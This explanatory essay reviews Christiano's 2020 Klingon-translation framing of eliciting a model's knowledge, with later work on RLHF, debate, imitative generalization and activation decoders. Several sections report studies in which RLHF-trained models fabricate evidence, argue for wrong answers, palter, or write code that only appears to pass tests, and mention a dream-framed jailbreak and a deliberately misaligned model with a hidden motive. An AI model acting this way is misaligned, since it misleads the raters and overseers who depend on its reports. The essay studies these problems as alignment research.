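# Paul Christiano's 2020 essay on unsupervised translation as an alignment problem

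## The essay and the question it asks

On 30 September 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, published a short essay about translating Klingon, the language of an alien species in *Star Trek*. He imagined that people have plenty of text in both English and Klingon, but no sentences known to match across the two languages and nobody who speaks both. A developer trains a GPT model (one of OpenAI's text predictors) on a mixture of the English and Klingon text, and it becomes fluent in both. In some sense the model now "knows" a lot about each language, so it ought to be able to translate a Klingon sentence into English, but it is much less clear how anyone would train it to do that.

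Unsupervised translation means learning to translate from two unmatched bodies of text, and researchers had published methods for it before 2020. Christiano wanted a model that could explain Klingon as well as translate it, because some Klingon concepts will have no English equivalent and the model will often be unsure what a term means. In such cases, a good response might explain that a phrase is an idiom for expressing great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal that most Klingon speakers know, perhaps something like a frog. He asked what objective (the score that training pushes a model to improve) would reward a model for "trying its best" to explain Klingon to an English speaker, including its doubts.

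### Why a fluent model is not yet a translator

Language models get their fluency from pre-training. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is one bit if p was 1/2 and ten bits if p was 1/1024. The only objective is to lower the total penalty over the whole text.

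Knowing something about what Klingon words refer to should help the model predict the next one, since a story about small animals continues differently from a story about starships. But training penalizes the model only for predicting the next Klingon word badly, not for failing to explain in English what the last one meant.

Developers commonly adapt a predictor to a particular task in one of two ways. The first is fine-tuning, in which they train it further on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 and instead used the second method, which is to place a few demonstrations in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and let the model continue the pattern. For English-to-French translation,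 the demonstrations are English sentences with their French translations. Both methods work for French because people already have correct translation pairs, but nobody has any for Klingon.

GPT-3 translated well between some human languages, but this is weak evidence about whether a model could translate Klingon. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, and many web pages are written by bilingual people who mix their languages. Christiano's case deliberately excludes bilingual speakers.

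Even when a prompt is entirely in English, a model that predicts text may not do what the user asks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a random web page, such a request could well be one item in a list of similar requests, and GPT-3 was continuing the page. If a prompt instead contains a Klingon word and asks in English what it means, the most likely continuation is whatever an English writer would have put there. No English writer knows the meaning, and a model that is better at predicting English text reproduces that ignorance more faithfully. When a reader suggested getting translations by clever prompting, Christiano answered that a smart model would at best forecast the conclusions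 human scholars might reach about Klingon.

The Moon landing problem was easy to fix. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired people to write good responses and to rank the model's own, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, using less than 2% of the computation and data used in pre-training. OpenAI described this as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Christiano wanted more or less the same for Klingon, but responses about the Moon landing are easier to judge because any adult can tell whether an explanation would suit a child.

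### What "trying" means

The essay's title originally called translation a "safety problem". A reader objected that this made bad translations sound dangerous, when the point was that translation involves difficulties parallel to those of advanced AI. Christiano agreed and changed the title to "intent alignment problem". He noted that "alignment" alone also had a drawback, because people speak of "aligning" two sets of text.

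In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compared such a system to a well-meaning human assistant. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, the assistant is still aligned. The assistant is wrong about what H likes, but the definition concerns only motives.

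For Klingon, a model can therefore be wrong about the frog and still be intent-aligned, as long as it passes on its best guess. If the model's predictions draw on a good idea of what a phrase means, but it gives the English reader something else, it has failed in the sense Christiano cares about, however fluent the English.

Christiano conceded that the definition is very imprecise and that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to a machine. He argued that a system is not necessarily trying to achieve the objective its training optimized. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that this is what humans are trying to achieve. Similarly, even a perfect objective for translating Klingon would not guarantee a model that tries to translate, though without one, training gives the model no particular reason to try.

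### Knowledge that people cannot get at

In June 2020, three months before the Klingon essay, Christiano had described this kind of trapped knowledge in general terms. To predict well what a woman called Alice will say next, a model may build up a detailed picture of her thoughts. People can test the predictions by waiting for Alice to speak, but they have no way to test a claim about what she is thinking. The model wouldn't provide such a claim anyway, because it outputs only predictions of her speech.

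Christiano called information accessible if people can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or get it by transfer. Transfer happens when the simplest model that provides one accessible fact also provides another fact. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow is an accurate simulation of physics, the same simulation may also predict next month, even though no one trained it to. The set of accessible information starts with what people can check unaided, then grows to include what they can check with its help and what transfers from it, until there is nothing new to add. Everything else is inaccessible. For instance, people can check what a bank statement shows, but how much money its owner really has may be inaccessible.

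Transfer is the less reliable route, and Christiano called it "dicey". One reader asked how it helps for a model to transfer correctly if nobody can tell that it has. Christiano replied that he counted only correct transfer as access, and admitted that this was hard to formalize. The reader was not satisfied. This was reasonable, because people can do little with a right answer that they can't tell from a wrong one.

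The Klingon case hardly depends on that dispute, because both routes fail at the start. Anyone can check a prediction of the next word in a Klingon text by looking at the text, but no English speaker knows Klingon, so none can check an explanation of what it means. Correct explanations are also unlikely to arise by transfer. The simplest predictor of Klingon outputs Klingon, and getting English explanations from it takes additional machinery, which Christiano calls a "last mile" and which training on prediction doesn't reward. Rewarding explanations that merely look plausible might build the wrong machinery, such as a habit of saying whatever the raters would believe.

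### GPT-3 and the people who rate it

Christiano thought this problem was about to become practical because of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had released their paper on the model in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its type. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations and 71.2% with several, without looking anything up. Christiano granted that GPT-3 was below human level in many ways, but said it had already picked up plenty of knowledge that any particular person hired to rate its output would lack. Once developers fine-tuned it on human ratings, the raters would be judging statements they could not check.

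A method for training models with human feedback was already available. In the same month as the essay, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, trained one model to predict which summary people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward for training another model to write summaries. The resulting summaries beat the human-written reference summaries. This is an impressive result, but the task was easy to judge because raters could read the post and see whether the summary distorted it. If the posts had been in Klingon, raters could have judged only the English summaries. By January 2022, OpenAI had made models trained with human feedback the default in its GPT-3 service.

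Hiring raters who know more, such as doctors for medicine or Spanish speakers for Spanish, could have solved much of the problem in 2020, because most of what GPT knew had come from some human. Christiano expected this approach to stop working when developers eventually trained models that produce new knowledge, say by searching over plans in realistic environments, or by writing code and learning what works. No human expert would have that knowledge. This is why the Klingon case assumes there are no bilingual speakers, not even rare and expensive ones.

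In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano suggested a way to study the problem before it fully arises. People would train a model on a subject that they do not understand but others do, and experts would then evaluate the result. For example, sighted people could check how well blind trainers had taught a model to describe pictures. He called this a warm-up, because in the final case there are no experts to check the model. He was also less sure about timing than the essay might suggest, telling Filan that AI might transform the world before it was regularly doing things that humans could not understand.

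### The business plan

Christiano's essay uses a short story about a company to show why it would matter if a model knew things it could not pass on. A model reads a business plan and reports an intuition that the plan will make a lot of money. It cannot give an argument the user could follow, because the intuition rests on an enormous number of small observations. The user has to decide whether to trust the intuition, and the only evidence they have is that similar ones have predicted well so far.

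If the user acts only on advice that comes with reasons people can check, and the model's intuitions are good, rivals who follow their own models' intuitions will do better and the cautious user will fall further behind. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described the same problem with higher stakes. An algorithm's outputs may be valuable but also likely to lead to disaster, in both cases for reasons its owner does not understand. Owners who decline to use them give up money that competitors can make, so the people willing to accept the risk end up in control.

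If the user instead goes along with the plan, they can judge it only by its results. Investors judge managers this way, but it is risky with an AI system because people can train or select one only on the results they measure, and they cannot measure everything they care about. Christiano's June essay described an extreme case, a company that makes every decision by running trials and keeping whatever raises some easily checked number. The company would sacrifice everything the number left out, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. The measurements could also be corrupted, since that can be an easier way to raise them than improving what they measure.

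Waiting longer before judging does not fully solve this problem. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that writes his email. If he has to say in advance which of two drafts is better, an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know far more than he does about which one will get a reply. Judging becomes easier if he waits for the reply, or for three years of friendship, but by then the AI has had more opportunity to influence the signs he judges by.

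The weakest part of the story is probably its first assumption, that a model's unexplained intuitions will often beat the best advice that comes with reasons, by enough to decide who wins in a market. If good reasons could support most of the conclusions that matter, the cautious user would lose little. Christiano had considered that possibility in June and was skeptical of it over the long term, though he said he did not know how bad the problem would be or how early it would appear. The Klingon essay does not settle this either. But the assumption is easy to grant for translation, because a fluent speaker usually understands a word much better than they could show by citing evidence.

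Christiano described the problem as the main focus of his conceptual work on alignment at the time. He thought it was the kind of difficulty that justified doubts among researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether alignment could keep up with machine learning. He was glad that the problem would soon also matter in practice, because he expected this to make it much easier for people who build models and people who worry about aligning them to work on the same thing.

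## Why existing training methods do not reward an honest translation

In 2020, developers could already train models to translate without bilingual teachers and use human judgment to improve a model's answers. Each of these methods rewards something developers can measure, but for Klingon, they can't measure whether the model's English answers convey what it has learned about the language.

### Unsupervised machine translation

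*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that the essay cites. The method trains a single network on English sentences and French sentences, with no pairs marked. The network has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which turns vectors back into a sentence in whichever language the developer selects. The goal is a shared representation, in which a French sentence and its English equivalent get nearly the same vectors, so that the network can translate a French sentence by encoding it and decoding the result as English.

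Training starts from a crude word-for-word dictionary that another algorithm infers from unpaired text. In denoising, the developer drops about one word in ten from a sentence, shuffles the rest by up to three places, and penalizes the network for failing to restore the original. In back-translation, the current model turns an English sentence into bad French, and the network has to recover the English from it. The original English sentence is the right answer, so this needs no human translator. The developer also trains a second network to identify a sentence's language from the encoder's vectors, and rewards the encoder when that network gets it wrong. The improved translator then produces better French, and the cycle repeats.

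After three rounds, the system had BLEU scores of 32.8 on English-to-French image captions and 15.1 on news. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. The same network trained on real pairs scored 56.8 and 28.0. On news, the unsupervised system did about as well as one trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, which was remarkable in 2017. Unlike a Klingon translator, it had the advantage of learning from two piles of text that discussed the same things in about the same proportions. Lample and colleagues made the piles by splitting collections of translated sentences so that neither pile contained a translation of a sentence in the other.

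Without sentence pairs, the team also needed a way to choose between versions of the model. They translated sentences into the other language and back, then compared the results with the originals. The correlation between this round-trip score and real translation quality was 0.95 when they used the score to decide when to stop training, and 0.75 when they used it to choose settings.

But a round trip can't detect an error that the model makes consistently in both directions. Suppose Klingon has two words, *vab* for "hot" and *lor* for "cold", and the translator swaps them. It turns *vab* into "cold", then turns "cold" back into *vab*, so the round trip recovers the original word even though the translation is wrong. Word frequencies may reveal the swap. If English writers use "hot" more often than "cold", and Klingons use *vab* more often than *lor*, the swapped words' frequencies won't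 match. This only helps if the two peoples talk about heat and cold in similar proportions, which they may not if Klingons live somewhere freezing. For French and English news, the inferred dictionary was already 84% accurate before training began, so there were few such errors.

Christiano had three complaints about methods like this. First, as far as he knew, none could produce a model that described its uncertainty or talked a reader through an expression with no English equivalent. This is because a note that a word probably means something like a frog earns no extra reward when the text is translated back, and the plain word "frog" may well translate back more accurately. Second, he saw no real reason to think the methods used everything a model understood, or that they would scale well. He found them impressive in practice, but thought they lagged behind the models' understanding. Third,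 he objected that they work only for translation. Back-translation needs a task that runs in both directions, and there is no reverse task that would check a model's intuition about a business plan.

### Prompting

Ofer, the reader who suggested clever prompting, wanted GPT to complete an English sentence. It began "The researchers analyzed the Klingon phrase", gave the phrase, and stopped just before the researchers' interpretation of it. In place of Klingon, he used the Hebrew for "paper clips". A large model could plausibly complete this sentence correctly, because the web contains plenty of English text explaining Hebrew.

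No such text exists for real Klingon. Christiano replied that the user therefore gets at best a prediction of what human scholars would conclude, and that the model "isn't actually going to expand what humans can do."

Such a prediction could still be very useful. If linguists would need ten years to decipher Klingon, a good forecast of their conclusions would save that time. But it would also repeat their mistakes. If they would take an idiom literally, a model that predicts well will give the literal meaning even when it understands the idiom, because that is what the researchers in the document would have written.

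Ofer accepted the point and proposed working in rounds. Developers would add each batch of translations to the English text, train the model further, and prompt it again, so that the imagined researchers could build on earlier results. This might get further than one prompt, but early mistakes would enter the training text along with the correct translations, and nobody could tell them apart.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

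RLHF for Klingon would work as it did for summaries. Raters would choose between two English explanations of a Klingon sentence, and a reward model would learn to predict their choices. But raters who don't know Klingon can judge only whether the English is clear and sounds like something a Klingon might say. Telling them to favor cautious explanations would not help much, because the model would learn to sound cautious about every word, including those it can translate accurately.

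*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. The team trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team hired 35 people to judge these answers and gave them the story and three minutes for each question. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

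After RLHF, people's approval of the outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, though the outputs were hardly more correct. People accepted wrong answers about a story 41% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. With a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, the figure rose from 47% to 70%, and for incorrect programs it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the students' tests.

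These numbers need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that the training had cut the stories off early. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story. When they fixed both problems for one of the story setups, while also using a newer model and making some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they still think that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

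The critique makes the study weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where raters can usually see what they are judging. But in the Klingon case, a reward model that cannot see the story is a fairly good stand-in for a rater who cannot read the sentence. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing text back, honesty became the easiest way to earn reward. When they kept their newer model but hid the text again, accuracy barely rose above chance. It did not fall, so a reward model that cannot see the text fails to reward the truth but does not necessarily make the trained model worse. The analogy is imperfect because the model answering the questions usually lacked the relevant text too, whereas a model fluent in Klingon would know what the sentence meant but have no reason to say so.

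*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports later results consistent with the original study. It compares an AI assistant before and after RLHF on tasks that include describing products in a marketplace. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common in the marketplace tasks.

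### Debate

Debate is meant to help a judge who knows less than the models. Two models argue for opposing answers, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that the debaters can break a large disagreement into smaller ones until they reach a point the judge can check directly. A false answer should then lose, because the opponent can show the judge the error.

In Christiano's example, one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims that it means "minor success". The debaters have no obvious way to reduce this disagreement to a smaller question. They can quote Klingon sentences that contain the word, but each is only weak evidence, and the answer depends on the average over a great many sentences.

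Debate works badly when the evidence for a translation is spread thinly across many sentences. Suppose, for illustration, that "qapla" really means "great success", and that 55% of its uses are in settings that fit this meaning slightly better, such as a victory feast, while 45% fit "minor success" slightly better. A single use then shifts the odds by only 11 to 9. Out of 400 independent uses, about 220 favor the true meaning and 180 the false one, and the surplus of 40 shifts the odds by (11/9)⁴⁰, or about 3,000 to 1. But the dishonest debater still has 180 genuine sentences to quote, so if each side presents its best ten, the judge learns almost nothing.

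The honest debater could ask the judge to count all 400 uses, but the debaters would first have to agree on which sentences describe a feast. That depends on what the rest of each sentence means, and Christiano pointed out that agreeing on this may be no simpler than settling the original dispute. He also doubted that the model could present the evidence even if the judge had unlimited patience. A person who can translate Spanish doesn't remember every document in which they saw a word, and GPT might not either.

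Ofer proposed having the debaters compete over the whole language at once, with each writing a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would draw a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary was more helpful for understanding it, perhaps while the debaters argued about that too. This would stop the dishonest debater from choosing the examples, but Ofer noted that a debater might still win by manipulating the judge.

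Christiano answered that this was basically his own proposal, in which a model explains Klingon to a person, but that he would change three things. Repeating a debate with full dictionaries throughout training would probably take too many resources. A dictionary also leaves out most of what a speaker knows, which is why a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is a mediocre translator. He therefore preferred a model that answers questions about meaning. Finally, he would measure whether the explanations helped someone predict the next word, rather than ask the judge which dictionary seemed helpful.

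Recent experiments on persuasion are relevant to the manipulation problem, although they didn't test debate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for shifting people's beliefs substantially increases misaligned behavior, including fabrication. Guidance about acceptable strategies, a stronger starting model and a reward that considers the methods used can improve both honesty and persuasiveness. Debate also discourages some dishonesty, because an opponent can show that an invented Klingon quotation isn't in the database. But if a debater quotes a real sentence and explains it wrongly, the judge has only one debater's word against the other's.

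Slanted evidence is also harder to recognize than false evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders argued for true or false answers, and judges then labeled their tactics. The judges agreed least about which statements were misleading, meaning technically true but likely to lead someone to the wrong answer. The truthful persuaders relied more on mathematics and general principles. A debater telling the truth about "qapla" can't use either, and the opponent could build most of a false case from real sentences.

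### How far translation without pairs has come

A year after the essay, an OpenAI team seemed to have come close to solving the translation half of the problem. In *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*, Han, Babuschkin and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 translate some sentences between English and French with no examples. They used the results as demonstrations in prompts to generate millions more translations, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. After 40 rounds of back-translation, their best model scored 42.1 BLEU on the English-to-French news test, compared with about 26 for GPT-3's first attempts and 15.1 for Lample and colleagues. The team concluded that the models had been "merely misaligned rather than deficient in knowledge about French", which is very close to how Christiano put it.

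However, GPT-3's training data almost certainly included translations. Han and colleagues acknowledged that large collections of web text are virtually guaranteed to contain examples of English–French translation. Their method adds no human translations after pre-training, but it depends on a first attempt that is good enough to improve, and GPT-3 may have learned to make that attempt from translations in its training data.

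Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, measured how much paired text a large model gets by accident. In the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, they found more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages, so PaLM had seen examples for all 44. They then trained smaller models without the detected translations. When translating major European languages into English with no demonstrations in the prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1. At 8 billion parameters, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, so larger models may depend less on pairs. But the filters missed some translations, and a larger model may also be better at using the ones that remain.

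Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, came closer to Christiano's setup. They trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English plus French, German or Spanish after removing every document they detected that mixed the languages. These documents were about 2% of the text, yet removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring just the documents that contained translations raised the score to 20.2, while restoring those that mixed languages without translating, which were five times as common, raised it only to 12.4.

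The filtered models still had similar representations for sentences with the same meaning in two languages. In a middle layer, the nearest match to a sentence was its translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% without the filtering. The match between individual words was noticeably worse. When asked for German, the English–German model produced German less than half the time and mostly repeated the English. When it did produce German, it often lost details, such as leaving out "immediately" or turning a man's "kids" into his "family". The model had connected much of the meaning across the two languages but still failed to express it, which looks a lot like Christiano's missing "last mile". However, the test still relied on some translation pairs, because each prompt included five examples of correct translations. French, German and Spanish also share an alphabet and much of their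 subject matter with English.

Of these systems, only the 2017 one learned to translate with no known pairs at any stage, but its text in both languages came from the same translated collections. Whale communication is closer to the Klingon case because no human speaks it. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked whether translation is possible in principle in such a case. They defined a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in both languages would give. Their method uses a language model to pick, from many possible translators, the one whose English output is most plausible overall.

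In one of their simplified models, a language consists of statements about relations between concepts, such as which animals eat which. With at least 99% probability, the share of statements that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most on the order of

(log n)/(α²d) + (1/α)·√(r·log n / m)

Here n is the number of concepts in English, r is the number in the unknown language, d is the average number of relations per concept, m is the number of sentences collected, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two languages' descriptions of the world match. Collecting more sentences shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. If two animals eat the same prey and have the same predators, no amount of text reveals which is which, just as round-trip translation does not reveal that "hot" and "cold" have been swapped. Richer languages have fewer such pairs. But because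 α is squared, halving it means each concept needs four times as many relations to keep the first term the same.

This is encouraging for translating Klingon, which is presumably a rich language, but the team tested the theory only on artificial languages. The experiments on this model used about ten concepts. The main analysis also assumes that every sentence has an exact English counterpart. But the mermaid might have to translate talk about the whales' sonar sense as "(something about echolocation)", and Christiano wanted an explanation in cases like this.

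Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, proposed a way to check whether a translator works using only its English output. The translator translates a text one segment at a time, and the test measures how often the translated segments make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents fluent English for each segment should fail, because its inventions will not fit together. On constructed languages and human languages with little data, they found that the scores correlated highly with those from ordinary tests that use reference translations. But a translation can be coherent and consistently wrong, so a translator that turned every great success into a minor one could still pass.

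## The proposed remedy: a helper that explains the language

Christiano's essay ends with an idea for rewarding something else, namely how much an explanation helps an English speaker predict Klingon text. He called it a "vague hope" rather than a concrete proposal. It has four steps:

1. While GPT trains on Klingon text, the developer trains a second model, the helper, to explain in English what Klingon phrases mean. The helper can also offer background facts and intuitions.
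2. Someone who knows no Klingon gets a passage from the text, reads the helper's explanations, and predicts the next word.
3. Training adjusts the helper so that these predictions improve.
4. A person with the same helper rates proposed English translations, and the developer uses the ratings to train a translator by reinforcement learning.

Ordinary RLHF fails on Klingon because raters can't tell a right explanation from a wrong one, but the second and third steps don't require them to. Suppose the helper explains that a passage is about a frog by a pond, and that one Klingon word means "jumped" and another means "invoiced". A person predicting the next word will choose the one for "jumped", and the text then shows whether they were right. Christiano chose this test because GPT also learned by predicting the next word. If a person with the helper predicts Klingon as well as GPT does, the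 helper has apparently passed on what GPT learned.

### An objective for explanations

The idea comes from *Learning the prior* (2020), which Christiano published in July of that year. It starts from a common problem in machine learning. A developer has a set D of questions with known answers and wants to answer a different set of questions, D*. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and then run it on D*, but the network may generalize in a way that no sensible person would. Christiano wanted the answers a person would give after absorbing all of D. Nobody can absorb billions of examples, so the developer looks for a text Z that a person can use instead, and chooses the Z that maximizes

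log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every pair (x, y) in D. In the Klingon case, x is the passage so far, y is the word that actually came next, and Z is everything the helper has to say about the language. Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z being true before seeing any data. f(y | x, Z) is the probability the person gives to y after reading x and taking Z for granted. Asking people about every word would take far too long, so f is a model that learns to imitate their answers. The logarithms are negative, so both terms are penalties, and in base 2 they are in bits. The new questions, D*, are the ones about proposed translations.

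*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of Z given the data is proportional to Prior(Z) times the probability of the data given Z. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The best Z is therefore the one a person would find most probable if they could study all the text. Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads.

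Each term in the sum involves only Z and one pair, so a person needs to judge only one data point at a time, and a computer can add up the results. This would help with "qapla", where each use is only weak evidence. In the earlier illustration, the sum over all 400 uses favors "great success" by 11.6 bits, the same 3,000 to 1 that a debate judge would never have seen. But people still have to give slightly different probabilities under the two meanings. If they round these differences away, adding up the uses won't favor either meaning.

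Charlie Steiner, a reader, asked what would stop f from learning the facts itself, which would make Z largely unnecessary. Christiano replied that training rewards f only for matching what a person would say given Z, so knowing Klingon would not increase f's reward. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a model could imitate people well in training and still give a rare, catastrophic answer later. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

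### Explanations that predict well but explain nothing

How well this works depends mostly on the prior. Here are some invented scores, in bits, for helpers that a person uses to predict 100 words of Klingon:

| Helper | Prior | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True glossary | −40 | −300 | −340 |
| Names the next word, under a strict prior | −500 | −100 | −600 |
| Names the next word, under a lenient prior | −100 | −100 | −200 |
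| Wrong glossary that predicts equally well | −41 | −300 | −341 |

With the true glossary, the person typically gives the correct word a probability of 1/8, a loss of three bits per word. A helper that just names the next word reduces this to one bit but teaches the person nothing about Klingon. It scores 260 bits worse than the true glossary under the strict prior and 140 bits better under the lenient one. Before seeing any data, people find the wrong glossary half as plausible as the true one, which puts it only one bit behind.

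More text makes the first problem worse. The helper that names the next word scores two bits better than the true glossary on every word, so even under the strict prior its total score is higher after 230 words. If the helper is a list of upcoming words, the list has to grow with the text, and people can keep penalizing it more. But a program that predicts Klingon stays the same size however much text it is used on, so the prior has to almost rule it out. The wrong glossary stays behind the true one by the same amount, as long as it keeps predicting equally well.

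Ethan Perez, an AI researcher, raised this objection in a comment on the essay. Suppose the text is a list of fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could say that this word comes next, or it could say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either would lead the person to the right word. The second is probably more dangerous, because when the person has to judge a translation, it could persuade them to reject a correct one for not mentioning pizza. A helper that only names the next word is obviously useless for that task.

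Christiano had similarly warned in the essay that, without a correct prior over helpers, the helper could "just be another copy of GPT-Klingon". He also wrote that he knew of no credible way to represent and work with a prior over complex programs. One reader thought that having a person make the predictions should help a lot, since wrong meanings would lead to wrong guesses. Many would, but the pineapple explanations lead to correct guesses even though they are wrong.

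In a later comment, Christiano said the essay had been a little too pessimistic about translation. He suggested that a very crude prior might be enough, one under which the helper "should mostly just explain the meaning of terms" and no particular meanings are strongly favored. In the invented example, such a prior could exclude the helper that names the next word, and the choice between glossaries would have to be based on the data.

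The data can often do this, because people know things about the world. Take the translator that swaps *vab* ("hot") and *lor* ("cold"), an error that round-trip translation cannot detect. A person using the swapped glossary who reads "the fire was" in Klingon will predict *lor*, but the next word will be *vab*. To avoid the penalty, the glossary would also have to get "fire" wrong, then "smoke" and "burn", and it becomes harder to keep the errors consistent with one another. This makes the crude prior fairly promising for translation. The equivalent rule for a business plan is much less clear, because the useful intuitions there are not about the meanings of terms.

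### When the explanation is as complex as the network

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021) gave the scheme the name it is now better known by, and explained it with dog photos. Barnes did the work with Christiano at OpenAI. In the labeled photos, every husky is on snow, but in the new ones some are on grass. Two rules fit the labeled photos equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or a husky is any picture with many white pixels in its lower half. A network may well learn the second. People find the first far more plausible, so the prior selects it, and people who follow it can then label huskies on grass. Barnes also suggested having people compare two candidate texts, since they can't rate the plausibility of a single glossary as a number, such as −40 bits.

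Barnes called imitative generalization "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The main difficulty is deciding what form Z should take. Plain text may be hopelessly long for some kinds of knowledge, such as instructions that would let a blind person recognize a husky by doing arithmetic on pixels. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", so that people can run the parts they could never follow in words.

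But the notes can be wrong too. If someone labels the network's snow detector as a husky detector, the annotated network fits the original photos just as well, so we again have to use the prior to detect the mistake. A person might notice, for example, that the supposed husky detector ignores ears, tails and fur.

Christiano originally imagined that Z might be as large as a library, with debate helping people find the relevant passages. About a year later, he instead expected Z to be about the same size as a neural network's parameters and to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", because it has to contain everything useful an ordinary network learned in order to compete with one. He worried that the scheme might just restate the original problem. A person reading GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at one per second would need more than 5,500 years, and would also have to say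 how plausible they are. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, also thought in 2022 that Z would probably end up being weights. Barnes said in an interview that they had nothing in mind that "actually seems like it would work".

### Putting a network's activity into words

More recent systems are designed to explain what a network has learned by translating its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one that resembles the helper, though they do not cite Christiano's essay. An encoder takes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and for each token passes on only 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, another copy of Llama with extra trainable parameters, uses these concepts to predict the next words of web text. The team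 trained the pair on 72 million tokens, then trained the decoder to answer questions about the original Llama.

In one test, the team tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. When asked what the model was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With another trick, removing the decoder's 16-concept limit more than tripled its success rate, so the limit had excluded much of the information Llama had.

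Huang and colleagues write that if the decoder were human, the concepts would be "human-legible by design". Because their decoder is a model, the concepts only have to be legible to that model. In one example, the active concepts that pointed to a male user included the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though the user had only asked about hormonal imbalances. These names may help a decoder guess the user's gender, but they are a poor explanation for a human reader.

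In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in ordinary English sentences and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded both models for accurate reconstruction. The versions trained on Anthropic's Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

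The descriptions are useful, but many of their details are made up. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four versions that Anthropic released for open models. A judge who saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the descriptions' claims. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Some unsupported claims may still be true of the network, which could already represent a word it will produce later, but this is unlikely to explain three wrong names. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

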